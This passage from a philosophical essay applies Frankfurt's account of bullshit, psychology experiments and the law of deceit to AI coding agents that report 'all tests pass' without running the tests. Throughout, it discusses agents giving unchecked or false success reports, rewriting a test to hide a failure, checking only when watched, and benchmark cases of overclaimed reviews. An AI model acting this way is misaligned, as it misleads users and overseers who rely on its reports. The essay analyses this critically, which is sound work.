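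John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, has tested what he calls the *insidious bullshit hypothesis*, that people judge bullshit less harshly than lies although it can do more harm. *Lies and bullshit* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants read an advertisement for a fictitious gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter.

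The news about the bullshitter did less to put people off the pizza than the news about the liar, both straight away and 14 days later. Both warnings lost some of their force over the two weeks, which psychologists call a *sleeper effect*. By the end, the attitudes of people who had heard about the bullshitter did not differ significantly from those of a control group. This looks like a mistake, because an advertisement by someone who doesn't care whether it is true is no reason to like a pizza, even two weeks later.

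Petrocelli and colleagues, however, found no sign that the warnings about the bullshitter and the liar faded at different rates. The warning about the bullshitter was weaker from the start.

*New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three newer experiments by Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran on belief in factual statements. In one, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them true, on an 11-point scale. The researchers attributed the statements to an average person, a liar or a bullshitter. Students gave the average person's statements the highest ratings and the liar's the lowest.

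It is reasonable to believe a known bullshitter more than a known liar. A walker who knows her guide is a bullshitter should give his advice a 50% chance of being right, compared with only 10% for a known liar's. An experiment can show that bullshit is insidious only if people in it believe bullshit more than they should.

The other two experiments come closer, because they use the *illusory truth effect*, the tendency to judge a statement as truer if one has seen it before. In one, 293 students first read 66 statements, some of them twice, and rated how interesting they were. Later they rated the truth of 88 statements, some repeated and some new. One group learned that the author had been told to include obvious lies, another learned that the author had been told to include statements made with no regard for the truth, and a third served as a control. Half the students got the warning before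 reading anything and half only before the final ratings.

A warning given before the reading reduced the illusory truth effect in every group. When the warning came afterward, students in the liar and control groups corrected their judgments, but those in the bullshit group did not. Repetition influenced the bullshit group more than it influenced any other group in the experiment.

Students might have assumed that a bullshitter says fewer false things than a liar. The third experiment, with 318 students, was designed to rule this out. Each group was told that exactly half the statements were false, lies or bullshit, depending on the group, and the pattern was the same. But these instructions don't quite equalise the groups. If half the statements are lies, about half are false, but if half are bullshit and bullshit is sometimes true, fewer than half may be false. Students warned about bullshit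 would then have some reason to discount the statements less, if they applied the warning mainly to those they had already read.

Dolan gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Petrocelli himself points out that the experiments used neutral, trivia-style statements and tested the effect of calling someone a bullshitter, not of real indifference to truth. He regards them as a test of one narrow effect, not of Frankfurt's claim about public life.

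Other research makes it less clear how much the source of a statement changes the effect of repetition. According to the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, the effect seems to appear whatever the source. The four experiments in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found that credible sources and repetition both made statements seem truer. Neither result contradicts Petrocelli's, but the claim that repetition makes statements seem truer when their source is labelled a bullshitter, but not when the source is labelled a liar, needs independent replication.

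Such experiments are also limited as tests of Frankfurt's claim because they all tell people what sort of speaker they are dealing with, while most bullshitters and liars do their damage before anyone has found them out. Until then, a hearer has only the words, and a liar and a bullshitter can use the same ones. The damage at that stage depends on how often the words are false, and a liar's usually are more often than a bullshitter's. The experiments suggest that bullshit may do relatively more damage later, when people learn the truth about its source but fail to revise what they believed.

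### Damage to the shared norm

People usually treat an exposed lie as a breach of the rule that speakers should tell the truth, and their anger helps maintain that rule. If people forgive bullshit more readily, it may weaken the rule with less resistance. This is probably the best version of Frankfurt's claim, and it is also the hardest to test.

Frankfurt's postscript doesn't establish that bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lying. Institutions do depend on respect for the difference between true and false, but, as Cassam notes, someone who thinks lies are worse can agree with that. Courts, for example, can hardly work if witnesses lie all the time.

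Frankfurt also complicates the matter by blaming the prevalence of bullshit partly on forms of scepticism that deny we can know how things really are. People who accept them give up on being accurate and try to be sincere instead. (He thought this made no sense, since we know ourselves no better than we know other things, and he ended the essay by calling sincerity bullshit.) If he is right about the role of scepticism, some of the loss of respect for truth comes before the bullshit and helps to cause it.

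Cova makes a similar point in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*. If bullshit is defined as whatever comes from indifference to truth, then it is a symptom, and the real threat is the indifference. Such a definition can explain what is wrong with the people who produce bullshit, but not what is wrong with bullshit itself. Cova proposes instead that a claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution but turns out to make a much less interesting one when a minimally competent person looks into it.

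Someone can bullshit in this sense while keeping track of the truth. A student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet might write on a CV that he was "responsible for data management, integration and integrity". He chose the words carefully so that nobody could call them false. Frankfurt's argument about the speaker doesn't apply to him, because he pays close attention to the facts. Readers of the CV may still get a false impression.

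Letters of reference show how exaggeration can damage a norm. Cova says professors exaggerate because a student whose letter is merely accurate will lose out to students with more flattering letters. Most of these professors care about truth and dislike exaggerating. Committees presumably learn to discount the praise, so the letters may not deceive many people. But the letters also become less informative, and an honest professor who calls a student "good" now harms the student. This damage comes from competition and has little to do with indifference to truth.

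Cova also suggests how bullshit could cause indifference to truth as well as result from it. Bullshit is enjoyable only as long as nobody looks at it closely, so people who enjoy it have a reason not to check it and to resent those who do. The evidence for this is thin. Cova cites studies in which people who found randomly generated sentences profound also tended to report being moved by them, which shows that people can enjoy bullshit but not that enjoying it makes them avoid checking.

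### Which claims carry over to AI reports

Frankfurt's claim that bullshitting weakens the speaker's own habit of attending to the truth applies least well to AI agents. An agent that skips the tests for one user doesn't usually become worse at checking for the next, because doing a task doesn't normally change the underlying model. Something similar can happen within a single long task. Once an agent has written "all tests pass", the sentence stays in its working text, and the agent may build on the claim as if it had checked. Training is a closer parallel to forming a habit. If graders reward unchecked reports, later versions of the model may check less, though because of the reward rather than the agent's own indulgence in bullshit.

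Bullshit from an AI model harms hearers in the same way as bullshit from a person, but on a much larger scale, because a model that bullshits gives the same sort of report to everyone who uses it. Asking a second copy of the model may not help much, since it probably has the same habit.

Suppose an agent reports success after every repair, one repair in ten fails, a check takes a minute, and an unnoticed failure wastes an hour. Over a hundred repairs, a user who checks everything spends 100 minutes and saves about 600. Checking is well worth the time, and it makes the report redundant. But if 10,000 people each ask for a hundred repairs, checking them all takes nearly 17,000 hours, much of which the agent could have saved by running the tests itself. If nobody checks, they are left with about 100,000 broken programs that they think are fixed.

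A quick check protects users better from bullshit than from lies. An agent that never ran the tests has no particular failure to hide, and the user can find any failure the tests detect by running them herself. An agent that saw a failure and wants to hide it might also rewrite the test so that it passes. But if the lying agent leaves its transcript alone, a user who reads it will find the failed run. The transcript of an agent that ran nothing shows her only that she still has to run the tests. The liar and the bullshitter at the fork differ in the same way.

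Some claims take a lot of work to check. To find out whether an agent has properly reviewed 240 proofs, someone may have to review them again. A user who believed a false claim of a complete review in OverclaimBench had no quick way to find the defects the agent had missed. In such cases, it makes little difference to the user whether the agent was lying or bullshitting, because the user will act on the review either way.

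The claim about the shared norm might also apply to AI agents, but nobody seems to have tested it. If enough agents write "all tests pass" as a matter of course, users may learn to skip over the sentence, as committees do with glowing references. An agent that had run the tests would then gain nothing by saying so. This damage should be easier to repair than with reference letters, because retraining one model can change its reports to all its users at once. Users can also ask for the test output along with the claim.

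## What blame bullshit carries and who bears it

Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lying, but he noticed that people resent it less. They often feel wronged when they catch someone lying, but are more likely to shrug off bullshit. Frankfurt left his readers to explain the difference. If people are too lenient about bullshit, AI agents' unchecked reports of success may deserve harsher criticism than they get. But the leniency may be justified, and it is unclear whether anyone can sensibly resent an AI agent.

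### Why people forgive bullshit

The philosopher Scott Kimbrough thinks we sympathise with bullshitters because they have a job to do and do it skilfully. He regards their victims as suckers, too lazy or too blinded by desire to see through them. He points out that a lot of bullshit is ordinary politeness, such as apologising to restore the peace without considering whether you are sorry.

Johnson replies in *Bullshit Advertising* that liars often have a job to do too, and their victims can be just as lazy, so neither point can explain why we judge liars more harshly than bullshitters. Some victims of bullshit are children, and others never had the chance to get a good education, so it is unfair to call them all suckers. Even when a victim is foolish, that doesn't excuse the culprit. Someone who sends his bank details to an email scammer has been a sucker, but the thief has still wronged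 him.

Johnson also thinks lies and their harms are generally easier to recognise than bullshit and its harms, so people and legal systems can guard against them more easily. If so, we are lenient toward bullshit partly because we fail to notice the damage it does.

In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) argues instead that the leniency is justified, because a liar who gets caught loses more credibility than a bullshitter does. He starts from the difference between what a speaker asserts and what she only implies. In a television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, twelve times whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. Howard never answered yes or no. He said that he had not overruled him, which implied that he hadn't threatened to either. Viewers then had reason to distrust what Howard implied, but they had also watched him avoid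 a plain lie even though doing so made him look undignified. Webber thinks this may even have made Howard's direct statements more credible.

Lying does wider damage than misleading someone with a hint, because if we can't trust a speaker's assertions, we can't trust her hints either. We take hints from her because we assume she is trying to be helpful, and a helpful speaker doesn't normally assert things she doesn't believe. Webber suggests that if the boy who cried wolf had only hinted at wolves, he could still have raised the alarm by saying outright that one had come.

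Webber places bullshit between misleading and lying by distinguishing two kinds of trust in a person's assertions. We may trust her to say only what she believes is true, or not to say what she believes is false. Someone who speaks with no belief either way betrays only the first kind of trust.

| What the speaker did | Can we trust her to say only what she believes? | Can we trust her not to say what she disbelieves? | Can we trust her hints? |
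|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by a hint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Made a bullshit assertion | No | Yes | No |
| Lied | No | No | No |

Webber concludes that, other things being equal, anyone who must depart from honesty should prefer misleading to bullshitting, and bullshitting to lying. But bullshit medical advice, for example, is worse than a lie that keeps a surprise party secret.

The "yes" in the bullshitter's row is doubtful. Webber counts any statement the speaker believes is false as a lie, so his bullshitter is someone who happens to have no belief on the matter. But catching her bullshitting doesn't tell us what she would have said if she had known the statement was false. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't see falsity as a reason to keep quiet, so we can't rely on him to avoid saying what he believes is false. Webber's ranking is more convincing for someone who will guess but won't contradict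 what she knows.

The same difference matters with agents. Some may skip the tests but always report a failure they see. A user can still learn something useful from such an agent if she asks the right question. Webber notes that asking a bullshitter whether his statement is true is useless, since he can answer with more bullshit, and recommends asking whether he believes it. With an agent, "Are you sure?" will probably produce another assurance, while "Did you run the tests?" is about something in its transcript. If the agent would also conceal a failure, the user can't rely on its answer to either question.

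### What a speaker owes the hearer

In *Bullshit Assertion*, Kotzee (2019) starts from the idea that telling someone a truth usually does them a favour, because they can use the information, while telling them a falsehood does them a disservice. Lying depends on people generally telling the truth, because if everyone lied all the time, nobody would listen and lying would be pointless.

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker should assert only what is true, what she believes, what she has good evidence for, or what she knows. Kotzee thinks the bullshitter breaks the rule about belief, and supports this with the way people call bullshit. When investigators asked Bill Clinton whether his lawyer had told a court something false, he replied that it depended on what the word "is" means. Kotzee thinks the natural retort is that Clinton didn't believe his own answer, rather than that he lacked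 evidence for it.

An agent that has convinced itself that the tests pass isn't bullshitting by this standard or by Easwaran's. But the user may still get less than she has a right to expect. Kotzee mentions that we often tell people their back pain is probably nothing serious without knowing whether it is. A friend can say this over lunch, but a doctor should examine the back first. "All tests pass" is more like the doctor's remark, because the user relies on it to decide whether to check the program herself.

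Johnson would blame some sincere speakers too. He describes *culpably confused* bullshit, such as a muddled essay by a student who could have done much better. She wants a good mark, so she cares whether her answers are true and isn't indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense. If her teacher learns that the essay was the best she could do, he stops calling it bullshit.

Johnson therefore proposes that a person bullshits when four conditions hold:

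1. She asserts or implies something.
2. She lets some competing interest outweigh her impartial interest in the truth, either when she says it or earlier, when she came to believe it.
3. She has no excuse for doing so.
4. If she says it outright, she doesn't believe it is false.

The interest has to compete with truth. A scientist who publishes sound research to become famous isn't bullshitting, because he still follows the evidence. An agent that has learned to finish quickly, and so convinces itself that its repair works, might be culpably confused if condition 3 can apply to an agent.

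Johnson argues that bullshitting is wrong on both utilitarian and Kantian grounds. Utilitarians judge an act by its expected effect on everyone's happiness. Johnson thinks bullshit does less harm than a lie because it is less likely to be false, but usually only the bullshitter can expect to gain from it. It also weakens people's ability to rely on one another's word, which John Stuart Mill considered the main support of social well-being. Kantians object to treating people merely as means. People need true information to make rational choices, and a bullshitting advertiser puts a sale ahead of that need. Johnson thinks this is still less vicious than giving someone information one believes is false.

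The utilitarian argument is less decisive for agents. If an agent's repairs nearly always work and the tests are slow, some users might reasonably prefer a quick repair without tests. But a user who thinks the tests have run can't make that choice, which is a good Kantian reason for the agent to say it skipped them.

Condition 3 makes it easier for Johnson to conclude that all bullshitting is wrong, because it excludes every case in which the speaker has an excuse. It is harder to decide which excuses to accept.

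English law treats some reckless speakers as harshly as liars. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Derry v Peek* (1889), which LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, a summary updated in March 2026, still calls good law. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which refused it for most of the tramways, and the company failed. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. The directors won because they honestly believed what they had said, and Herschell said that carelessness alone falls far short of fraud. But he added that someone who shuts his eyes to the facts, or deliberately avoids inquiring, is just as fraudulent as someone who knows his statement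 is false. So a human programmer who falsely told a client that the tests passed could be guilty of fraud if she had skipped them to avoid seeing a failure, but not if she honestly assumed they would pass. This parallels bullshit only in part, because the law of deceit requires a false statement that causes a loss, and bullshit may be true.

### Blaming an agent and criticising its output

Suppose the maker of a smoke alarm wired its green light to the battery instead of the sensor, so the light stays green when the sensor fails. We can call the light misleading and the alarm dangerous, and throw the alarm away, without blaming it. Blaming someone means holding a wrong against them, which makes sense only if they could have understood what they were doing and acted better.

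Calling a report soft bullshit criticizes the report. A program without intentions can produce soft bullshit, so the label doesn't mean that the program did anything wrong. If we blame a person for soft bullshit, we rely on the further fact that she could have cared about the truth and didn't.

Kotzee makes a similar distinction about people. He imagines reading a little about cold fusion on the internet and then earnestly declaring that a particular device is our best hope of getting power from it. He says he would be "merely talking shit", not bullshitting. His claim would deserve the insult even though he hadn't tried to fool anyone.

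Some of Johnson's excuses could apply to an agent. A man whose illness makes him rave isn't bullshitting if he is doing his best to tell the truth. Neither is a hostage who declares at gunpoint that a verse of the Koran is true, with no idea what it says. Johnson also wouldn't call a five-year-old a bullshitter for repeating her parents' bullshit at kindergarten. The child is the closest parallel to an agent that learned from its graders to sound successful, because neither chose who taught them.

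The parallel is imperfect because the child can't easily investigate her parents' beliefs, while the agent can run the tests with one command. If it runs them only when it expects an engineer to look, it can't be excused as unable to check. It might still be excused if it is incapable of caring about anything, and experiments on agents so far haven't settled whether it is.

It is also unclear what reproaching an agent would achieve. Webber thinks we should reproach dishonest speakers because we all need credible informants, and reproach gives people a reason to protect their credibility. A user who reproaches an agent may get it to run the tests for the rest of the conversation, but only the developer can retrain the model. If reproach is meant to make agents more reliable, it should mostly go to the developer.

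### The developer, the firm and the user

Suppose Maya, a freelance programmer, uses a coding agent to fix an online shop's payment page. The agent reports that all tests pass, although it never ran them. Maya tells the shop that she has fixed and tested the page. The page then charges 200 customers twice.

How much blame the agent's developer bears depends on what it knew. If its graders rewarded apparent success and nobody there had any reason to suspect it, the developer was careless at most. Anthropic and OpenAI can hardly claim ignorance now, since both discuss false claims of success in their own system cards. They deserve credit for publishing this, but a company that releases a product with a known fault needs a good reason and should at least warn people clearly.

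Researchers haven't established that rewards caused most of these reports, so it would be premature to blame a developer for teaching its model to make them. But the developer is best placed to retrain the model, so it has a duty to work on the problem whatever the cause.

Developers also publish standards that we can hold them to. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, and honesty should work much like an absolute rule, though it isn't one. Anthropic writes that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" the people it deals with (quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*). According to a summary of the constitution, Claude should also be calibrated, meaning its confidence should match its evidence.

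An agent that saw a test fail and reported "all tests pass" would break the rule against lying. An agent that knows it never ran the tests would break the rule against deception by suggesting that it did. But if the agent mistook its plan for a record of what it did, or claimed only that the bug is fixed, the standard that matters is calibration, because an agent that hasn't checked should not sound as sure as one that has.

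A written standard doesn't show how a model behaves. Claude Opus 5, released months after the constitution, still falsely claimed many times in OverclaimBench to have done a complete review. Similarly, a bank whose handbook requires honesty may still pay bonuses that encourage staff to exaggerate. The handbook wouldn't excuse the bank, and would make it harder for the managers to say they didn't know what honesty required. Anthropic also releases evaluations of where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, which are more useful to an outsider than the standard alone.

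The firm that built Maya's coding product may not be able to retrain the model, but it can make the product run the tests before the agent reports, or show the test output next to the agent's claim. If it does neither and advertises an agent that checks its own work, it is to blame for what users assume as a result, even if the model's developer isn't.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found a similar mismatch between companies' descriptions of their chatbots and their disclaimers. Microsoft compared the new Bing to a research assistant, but also told users to apply their own judgement and double-check the facts before acting on its answers. A company that does both encourages people to trust its product but leaves them to take the blame for doing so.

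Maya is at fault too, because she told the shop she had tested the page. If the agent's reports had always been accurate before, she was careless, and perhaps claimed credit that wasn't hers. If she had caught it making false reports before and passed this one on without caring whether it was true, she was bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues would then say she was using a bullshit machine. The shop had no easy way to inspect the agent's transcript and had hired Maya so that it wouldn't need to.

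Maya's fault doesn't reduce anyone else's. She could have prevented the double charges by running the tests, and the firm could have prevented them by building that step into its product. Each of them can be fully to blame for not doing so.

### Whether the word lets the makers off

The Glasgow philosophers worried that "hallucination" shifts blame away from the people who build and use chatbots. Calling a chatbot a "bullshitter" could do the same, perhaps more effectively, because it makes the chatbot the culprit. A company could apologise for its bullshitting model as an employer apologises for a rogue employee, and its customers might not ask how the model came to behave that way.

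People don't always use the word like this, however. Companies that leave callers on hold often play a message telling them that their call is important. Johnson, who takes the example from the writer Laura Penny, considers the message a clear case of bullshit, since the company cares only about the impression it makes. Callers may well agree, but they blame the company, not the recording. Bergstrom and Ogbunu used "bullshit" in much the same way when they attributed the intention behind ChatGPT's output to its designers.

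But nobody at an AI developer chose the words "all tests pass" for Maya, whereas someone at the phone company wrote the message. A better comparison is a sales manager who pays commission on every signed contract and never asks what his staff promised the customers. He can't excuse himself by saying he never told anyone to exaggerate. We can call his salesmen bullshitters and still blame him for what he rewarded and what he failed to check. Calling a model a bullshitter doesn't logically excuse its makers either, but it may distract people from them. It is safer to call the report bullshit and then ask who could have prevented it.

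Wachter and colleagues prefer the term *careless speech*, meaning speech that lacks appropriate care for the truth. They don't think a language model can care about anything, so they attribute the lack of care to the decisions of the companies that provide the model. Like Gunkel and Coghlan, they think "bullshit" doesn't quite fit models trained partly to give true answers.

By their definition, careless speech answers a request for factual information, and an average user would reasonably take it as true. It must also have at least one of several faults, such as a false statement, missing context, no sign of uncertainty or a reference that doesn't support the claim. If an agent never ran the tests, "Fixed, and all tests pass" probably qualifies even if the tests would pass, because it gives no sign of uncertainty. A false report would also qualify if the agent ran the tests carefully but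 misread one line. The term therefore doesn't separate carelessness from honest error in the agent, but it suits a rule for companies because nobody has to work out what the model believed.

Wachter and colleagues want such a rule to become law, as a duty on providers to reduce careless speech. They found few duties to tell the truth in European Union law, and most of those apply only to particular sectors, professions or state bodies. Their proposal draws partly on a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Wachter says that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

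A general duty of this kind would be hard to enforce because, as Wachter and colleagues accept, people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. A narrower duty would be much easier to apply to agents. The law could require providers to take reasonable care that an agent doesn't report test runs missing from its transcript, which a program can check. Lord Herschell saw a similar gap in 1889. He thought there was much to be said for making company directors liable when they failed to take reasonable care over a prospectus, but he wanted Parliament to create that liability so that courts wouldn't have to stretch the meaning of fraud. A duty of care on AI providers would also avoid stretching it, because an injured user wouldn't have to prove that the model had lied or that its makers had meant it to.
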